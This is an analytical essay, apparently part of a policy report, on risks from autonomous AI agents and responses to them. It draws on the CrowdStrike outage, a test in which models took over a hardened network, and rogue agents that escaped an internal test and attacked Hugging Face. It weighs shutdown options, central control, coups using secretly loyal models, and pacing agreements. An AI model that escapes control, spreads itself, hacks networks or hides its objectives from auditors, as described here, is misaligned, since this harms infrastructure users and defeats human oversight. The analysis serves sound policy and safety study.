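An accident in 2024 gives some idea of how much damage shared software can do when it fails. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals, banks and government offices relied on many of them. Ortutay notes that the outage showed how much the world depends on a few providers of key computing services.

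The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Amodei's "hundreds of billions" would mean at least $200 billion, about 37 times as much. The real gap is smaller, because Parametrix did not count small businesses or other countries, but a botnet would still have to do far more damage than the worst recent outage to match his figure.

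CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Every affected machine had the same fault, so the same repair worked on all of them, and nearly all were running again within ten days. An adversary that adapts could delete backups, use a different flaw after each repair, or wait until engineers had reconnected a machine and then attack it again. Recovery from such an attack could take much longer, and hospitals that can work from paper records for a day may be unable to do so for a month.

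But the outage is a poor guide to how far an attack would spread, because CrowdStrike already had deep access to millions of machines, which an attacker would first have to gain. It also probably makes recovery look too easy. An attacker that broke into a company like CrowdStrike could reach as many machines as the accident did and keep attacking while people tried to recover.

### Breaking into a hardened network

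The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help.

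Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July, never succeeded. These results support Amodei's assumption that capabilities are rising fast. Trying the same attack on 1,000 networks would cost about $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

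Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access. According to Thesis9, the result does not show that someone could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

These conditions matter to different degrees for agents acting on their own goals. Safeguards mainly stop customers from misusing a model, and OpenAI's agents in July ran without them, so leaving them off was realistic for an internal test that goes wrong. The lack of defenders matters more, since a good security team might notice an agent trying one tool after another. However, intrusions often go unnoticed for days, and GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day. The extra access is the best reason for caution,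 because getting the first foothold can be the hardest part. But real organisations often leave passwords exposed, which is how the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can find flaws with the same models that attackers use. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several advanced models to search a test version of the institute's cloud platform. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month.

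A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a published fix into a working attack. A company that takes a week to install the fix is exposed for two days, and a hospital that takes six months is exposed for about 175. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for six days and the hospital for about 179. The hospital's exposure hardly changes, but attacking it takes less work. Many slow organisations have been safe mainly because nobody had time to attack them all. Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to patch software and build defences.

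Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker can easily tell whether an attack worked, and automated tools do well with such clear feedback. Defenders often have no clear sign of success. They also work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, while a failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. Chismon still thinks defenders can use AI for low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports.

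The first signs fit his view. In September and again in early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in patching. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Human attackers were using cheap open-weight models and ready-made hacking software to exploit old weaknesses faster, and none of the attacks exploited new kinds of weakness. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of spending too little on technology.

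These attacks show how exposed institutions are, but they aren't evidence that AI systems have their own goals. Aguirre sees no obvious motive for an AI system to attack a hospital but thinks a criminal after a ransom might well use one to do it. The hospital's defences are much the same either way. It may be harder to tell who was responsible. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, and Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted in Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, points out that this stops working if everyone uses agents with the same tactics.

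Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. Defense One reports that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out how the agents had got in, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them. The engineers used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Switching agents off

A developer or cloud provider can quickly stop agents on its own machines once somebody has found them. A few companies own much of the hardware that can run a strong model, and this concentration makes agents easier to stop, though the same kind of concentration made the CrowdStrike outage so damaging.

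Finding the right account is harder. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are hosting rogue agents, knowingly or not, and a detector that judges 99% of customers correctly. The detector would find 99 of the 100 hosts but also flag about 10,000 innocent customers. If the provider cut off everyone flagged at once, it would shut down about 100 innocent customers for each rogue host. It could check each case first, but that would give the agents time to move. Providers would also have to cooperate across borders, since an agent that loses its account in one country can open another elsewhere.

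Agents on stolen machines are harder still to shut down, because thousands of owners may have to act. Police have often stopped ordinary botnets by seizing the servers that send commands. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries did this to Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malware, but it was active again by November. Agents that each run their own model need no central server. But Guan and colleagues' worm had a similar weak point because copies on ordinary machines depended on a few machines with GPUs. Disconnecting those would have disabled many copies at once.

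If these methods failed, governments would have only drastic ones left. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), and none was a dependable solution:

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Governments could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics below. In 1962 an American test of this kind over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. Covering a continent would take many explosions, which could also destroy power grids and satellites and might look like the start of a nuclear war. Shielded data centres could survive.
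- **A global internet shutdown.** Nobody has a single switch for the internet, so governments would need tens of thousands of separate networks to disconnect. Payments, deliveries and much of medicine would stop, and the people organising the response would lose their own means of communication. Agents would keep running on the machines they had already reached and could spread again after reconnection.
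- **AI against AI.** People could release programs that hunt down rogue agents or multiply and use up the computing power the agents need. These programs would also take over other people's machines, and their makers would need to be able to stop them afterwards.

The first two could easily do more harm than the agents, so they make sense only if the alternative is worse than losing modern infrastructure for months. A government would also have to decide before the agents had spread too widely, when it would have the least evidence that it needed such measures. The threat of a shutdown might deter agents that only want computing power. A global shutdown would be pointless if the agents were hidden in one company and staff could disconnect the building.

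### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions could also slip out of human control even if every AI system did what its users asked. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, quit or refuse orders, even where they cannot vote.

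If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply than people, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. As wages fell, governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would have less reason to listen to workers. Companies could use their wealth to influence the law, and AI-written media could influence what voters wanted. People might notice the change and still be unable to reverse it, because by then they would have little bargaining power.

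Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil, whose rulers often depend little on their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite enormous oil revenues, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its case suggests that people can keep control if they secure it before they lose their economic importance. Citizens could also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, as long as the law protected their property.

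The argument does not depend on agents having independent goals, and defences against hacking would not address it. It is weakest in assuming that competition will overwhelm every attempt to keep people in charge. Voters have often accepted slower growth in return for protections such as limits on working hours. The argument also makes Cotra's scenario easier to believe, because a company that already relied on AI to run its operations and check its security would have fewer people able to notice that something was wrong.

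### What experts expect

Specialists disagree partly because they come from different fields. The AI safety community has largely treated the incidents of 2026 as a crisis of alignment. Security specialists such as Guerrero-Saade, who called the Hugging Face case negligence, look first at the controls that failed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between the two communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Better controls would help whichever view is right, but they would be a less lasting answer if agents kept getting better at defeating them.

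*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey. In this Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025, and could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. If practical countermeasures were taken, they still put five risks above 10%.

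"Dangerous capabilities" tied with competition between developers for the highest average severity, and had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The category includes deception, hacking and self-proliferation. It covers deliberate misuse and accidents as well as misaligned AI, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the risk from agents with their own goals alone.

In this study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Amodei's botnet would qualify even if nobody died. Human extinction is far more extreme, and Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes it this century.

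The separate figures are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several of them. The experts' answers therefore imply a lower total, though nobody can tell how much lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The experts gave their answers months before the attack on Hugging Face and about a year before a model first got through Zero Energy.

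## Does the danger justify central control of AI?

A careful developer can avoid causing a disaster but can't stop a careless one. Some people therefore think that safety requires central control, which means placing the development or use of advanced AI under one authority, whether a company, a state or an international body. Their argument has five premises:

1. A single uncontrolled deployment of AI agents could do vast harm.
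2. Many actors could cause one, through malice, carelessness or pressure to keep up with rivals.
3. Nobody can rely on defences to contain the harm once it begins.
4. Only an authority able to stop every one of these actors can prevent it.
5. The harm would be bad enough to outweigh the dangers of creating such an authority.

The conclusion does not follow without the last premise, which is easy to overlook. A city could prevent most burglaries by searching every home each night, but few people would want those searches.

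### Bostrom's urn

The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear bombs were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. There are always a few people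 who would destroy a city even if it meant dying themselves, and such easily made bombs would have let them do it.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

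The story about easy bombs depends on a malicious person, but AI agents with independent goals could do harm that nobody wanted. Bostrom also describes a case in which responsible people go ahead with a technology after ordinary checks, and it turns out to be catastrophic. In another, the leader in a race to build superintelligence must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

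He argues that protecting the world against most black balls would require both policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck, while AI systems analyze the recordings and alert officers. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

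Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already named the most complete form of central control. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could end arms races, which rival states may be unable to do. Bostrom says that his argument counts in favour of the tags and a world government, but he recommends neither and leaves open whether the arguments against them are stronger.

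### Licences, national projects and a world monopoly

Actual proposals for AI are less sweeping. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggests regulating advanced AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Companies would still build and own their models. But any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

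OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic released the detailed version of Amodei's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, and most of what the plan depends on does not exist yet.

A national project would go further and put one organisation in charge of building advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, notes that a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Such a project could pool the computing power of companies that now compete.

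In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one international body be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud providers refuse any training run outside the consortium above a set limit, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would also track specialised AI chips and restrict exports to non-member countries. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet and share the benefits among its members. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

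| Form of control | What the authority controls | Premise it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licensing | Release of the largest models in one country | Many actors could cause a disaster, so it checks their models | Models in use only inside a company, foreign developers, open-weight models already in circulation |
| One national project | Development of the most advanced models in one country | Many actors could cause a disaster, so it leaves one at home | Foreign developers, the project's own mistakes |
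| International monopoly | All large training runs in member states | Only an authority that can stop every actor is enough | Non-members, small models, the monopoly's own mistakes |

The US government has already controlled a release. In June 2026 two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were offline while the company negotiated with officials. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the government cited a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and that Anthropic disputed its severity. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), officials at first demanded a guarantee that none of Anthropic's most advanced models could be jailbroken. Security experts said this might be impossible, and Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop the whole industry from releasing new models. After two weeks of talks, the Department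 of Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5.

The case shows that a government can act quickly against a release, but may set an impossible standard if nobody has agreed on a test beforehand. The two sides began working on a shared way to assess jailbreaks while the models were still offline.

### Could one deployment do that much harm?

Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The botnet Amodei forecasts would do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, far more than any incident so far, but would still fall well short of that definition. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so halving it for a decade would cost over $500 trillion, more than 500 times the damage from the botnet.

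Bostrom set his threshold for harm high so that preventing the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Someone who would wear a camera to save cities from destruction could reasonably refuse to wear one to prevent an expensive month without the internet. Amodei also thinks the response should depend on the danger. He compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if their makers are careless, and says that governments may need stricter rules if AI becomes more like nuclear material.

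Bostrom would reply that by then it may be too late. Treaties and surveillance systems take years to set up, while a black ball might leave only days to respond. Even though both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This is a good reason to prepare early, for instance by training inspectors who understand how a large AI company works, but a weaker reason to build mass surveillance early, because Bostrom concedes that even a standby system would make oppression easier.

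The economist Robin Hanson doubts that destruction is getting easier. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also warns that "bad cases make bad law", because policies designed for very unlikely extremes may work badly the rest of the time.

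Computer security may soon provide the kind of data he asks for, since the newest models can cheaply take over a test network that an earlier model failed to take over. But this measures the cost of an attack in a test without defenders, and the total damage that small groups do with such tools could stay flat if companies improve their security.

### Would fewer developers mean fewer accidents?

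Suppose that 30 developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disastrous loss of control, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With five developers it would be about 5%, and with one developer 1%. The number 30 is realistic, since Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30 actors could gather enough computing power to train a leading model, though the estimate dates from 2023.

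This calculation assumes that each developer adds the same risk, however much work it does. But the worst incident of 2026 began inside a leading laboratory, during tests involving tens of thousands of agents. If the risk depends on how many agents people run and how carefully they run them, a monopoly that took over the work of all 30 developers could have just as many accidents. It would be safer only if it ran fewer dangerous tests or took more care.

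A developer without rivals can be more careful because it loses less by pausing. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and would not build more capable ones until it had shown that these were safe. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research. A single Western project would still have a rival in China. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models, so it is unclear whether the race would slow.

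Licensing would miss models that are still being tested. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, which an authority that examined models only before release would have had no reason to look at. Amodei's plan includes security standards and prompt reporting of serious incidents, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to cover developing and using a model as well as deploying it. But as Amodei describes it, the government's power to block a model applies to deployment. To prevent an accident like the one in July, inspectors would need the power to stop a test inside the company.

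### Is it too late to control open-weight models?

The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built used an open-weight model, so no provider could have refused its requests or closed its account. Supporters of central control can argue that an authority must therefore be stricter and act before anyone publishes a model, because nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Opponents can argue that this proves control comes too late, because anyone can already download a model like the one the worm used.

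Each side is right about different models. An authority that wanted to remove existing open-weight models would have to search private computers worldwide, but it could still prevent people from training and publishing more capable ones. The best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so once a closed model gained a dangerous ability, an authority would have roughly that long to stop it from spreading.

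Limits on computing power become harder to enforce as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁴ in just over two years, below MAGIC's limit. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this problem and would lower the limit over time. But each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the ban, and the authority would eventually have to watch far more than 30 organisations.

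The monopoly would also be allowed to exceed the limit. If nobody knows how to train such models safely, an international consortium doesn't know how any more than a company does. MAGIC would try to solve this by developing new kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control, but Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far that this would work.

### Will defences stay weak?

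The argument is right that nobody can count on defences at present, since many organisations are slow to fix flaws and notice intruders. But this could change. Bostrom himself describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough.

If AI helped engineers repair most old software over the next five years, an authority with permanent powers would outlast the reason for creating it. A legislature can give a licensing law an expiry date, but a world monopoly on advanced AI would be much harder to end because nobody outside it would have comparable technology.

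### Does an authority have to stop everyone?

If bombs were easy to make, stopping most of the people who wanted to use them would not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, since the remaining half would probably be enough to cause it.

Accidents at large developers are different because a country can reduce the risk by regulating its own developers, even if other countries do nothing. In the example above, reducing the number of developers from 30 to 15 would cut the yearly risk from 26% to 14%. Keeping all 30 and making each half as likely to have an accident would have the same effect.

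An authority would need the power to stop every actor only if a small group with modest equipment could do vast harm. The evidence that one could is still thin. Guan and colleagues' worm spread through a network with no security software, and the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in November exploited old kinds of weakness. If a small group could do such harm, a monopoly on large training runs would not be enough, because the group could use a model that already existed. Preventing that would require something like Bostrom's freedom tags.

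### What if the authority goes wrong?

Forethought argues that AI systems could help a small group to seize power, because they could replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders. Its report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and describes three dangers:

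- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could have AI systems built to obey them personally. A head of state, for example, might insist on this for military robots as commander-in-chief.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. That model could then pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

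These dangers exist even with several competing developers, but a single project would make them worse. It would know far more than any outsider about how to hide a loyalty in a model, and no comparable rival system could check its work. It would also have less reason to sell access to its best models, because it would have no competitors.

Whether a model has a hidden loyalty or an independent goal, inspectors have to find an objective that it doesn't reveal. If the project's auditors used its own AI systems to help, those systems might share the objective. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a mild version of this problem when they had to rely on one of the models involved to read the agents' transcripts.

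A single project would also be a single point of failure, because governments and armed forces would depend on one supplier and one flaw could affect all their systems at once. Bostrom writes of a singleton that "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. If a world government adopted such a policy, there would be no other states to move to, compete with or learn from.

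Rival developers might also help to contain an accident. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, but suppose that five developers each have a 5% chance of losing control of their agents, and that in 80% of cases the other four help to stop the damage in time. The chance of at least one uncontained failure is then about 4.9%, almost the same as for a single project with a 5% chance of failing and no one to help. If the others could contain only half of the failures, the risk with five developers would be about 12%, and the single project would be much safer. A monopoly careful enough to halve its own risk to 2.5% would be safer in either case.

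In its 2024 report, Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce other risks. Such a project would have less reason to hurry, could spend more on safety, and might more easily stop thieves, or the AI systems themselves, from copying the models' parameters. Forethought is less sure about the security benefit, because a single project would also be a more tempting target. It concludes that centralising Western development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

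### Do incumbents gain from the rules they propose?

Amodei runs one of the companies that his proposed law would regulate. Large companies can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue, so strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Forethought warns that a leading developer could extend its lead by lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

Anthropic's own proposal does not fit the simplest version of this suspicion, because it would exempt start-ups until they were already large. Its framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption leaves a safety gap, because a small company could publish a dangerous model without being covered. The framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense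 later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Companies may have more influence in keeping rules mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state AI bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Lobbying may explain this, or legislators may prefer rules they know companies can follow.

A draft federal law would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It would override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but if Congress got those rules wrong, no state could try better ones during the three years.

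The conflict of interest is greatest with a monopoly. A government that creates one will probably need the staff and technology of the leading AI developers, and may give them the contract. The law would then protect them from all competition.

### Can anyone hold the authority to its limits?

Defenders of central control reply that people can design the authority so that no one person or country commands it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most concrete plan, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that several countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the training of comparable models outside the project.

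The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted parameters, and it would take six of them to unlock the model. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

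These devices address the same commitment problem that makes it hard for AI systems and people to trust each other's promises. A project that becomes far more powerful than its overseers will gain by ignoring rules it accepted when it was weak. A split key constrains the project more than a written promise does, if the project cannot train a new model without the other key-holders. But half the data centres would be on American soil, so the United States might be able to disable the switches before anyone used them.

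The second safeguard is outside auditing. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to a model's parameters, training data and training code. Audits work best when there are several developers, because auditors can then hire people who have built similar systems elsewhere. In a monopoly, almost everyone with that knowledge would have worked for the organisation under audit.

Limits on the government's power over AI are easier to enforce when that power is narrow. Amodei would let the government block models only for his four risks and would add protection against political favouritism. If officials blocked a model because it criticised the president, the company could argue in court that this was not one of the four risks, but a court could do little about a project that already controlled the army's robots.

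According to Forethought's 2024 report, such safeguards would be a matter of policy, so a project could drop them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. The problem would be worst if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence could then decide what happened to the whole world, and could choose whether to give any of that power back.

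But this is also a reason to worry about private companies. The most advanced models are becoming so expensive to build that only a few companies may be able to afford them, and one could pull far ahead without any government planning it. A public project with courts and foreign partners might then be a better guardian than a chief executive. The 2026 plan tentatively ranks an international project above well-regulated private companies, although the 2024 report argued against a single Western project. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a main aim of the later plan is to stop any single country from controlling the result.

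### How many people could cause a catastrophe?

The case for central control depends most on how many actors could cause a catastrophe and how soon that number will grow. If only a few large developers could cause one, inspectors could visit them all, and licensing would be enough provided it covered what companies do with their models before release. The accidents of 2026 are of this kind and are a strong argument for such oversight.

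If thousands of people could already cause a catastrophe with models they have downloaded, a monopoly on training would come too late, and only surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes would stop them all. The evidence so far is much too weak to justify such surveillance.

A monopoly makes most sense in the intermediate case, where only a few developers can build a catastrophic system today but many will soon be able to unless someone stops them. Even then, a monopoly would have to be much safer than several well-regulated developers to make up for the risk that somebody uses it to seize power. Efficiency gains and the short lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed models suggest that dangerous abilities could spread quickly. But the argument for a monopoly also requires that the abilities about to spread would be catastrophic in the hands of a small group, and nobody has shown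 this.

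## Could developers and governments agree to slow down?

Developers could stay separate and agree to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced models grow. Rivals could still check one another's work, and nobody would have to hand the technology to a single authority. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

### Why developers race when they would rather not

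Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer then gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does.

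An agreement can change this if violators are penalized. If inspectors discover a violation with probability *d*, and the violator then loses *F*, slowing down is the better choice when *d* × *F* exceeds 1. With a penalty of 5, inspectors need to catch more than a fifth of violations. With no penalty, even catching all of them makes no difference unless the other developer responds by racing too.

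Developers may be in an easier position than this. If a developer that races alone risks a disaster with its own agents, its payoff might be 2 instead of 4. Each developer would then prefer to slow down if the other did, and would mainly need proof that the other was slowing down. Sam Altman seems to have moved towards this view. Axios reports that the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that Altman later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

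### From a letter to a plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

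Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed that month. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act as agents. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argues, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

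1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

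In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation, which are summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, which would close a gap in licensing schemes that cover only finished products. The law would also require embedded evaluators, bar developers from crossing capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor.

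Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Even if AI reduced all other development time to nothing, a developer could complete at most 26 rounds of improvement a year with a 14-day wait after each new model, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule doesn't limit the size of each improvement. It also covers only models that advance the frontier, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

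Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei called this a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. A delay is useful only if people work on the problem in the meantime, so these transfers may matter more than the six-week delay itself.

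### What can outside evaluators see and publish?

Anthropic began with METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The METR team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

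METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much these categories can cover. The report says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR described the missing evidence as best it could, but readers have to take its word for what that evidence showed.

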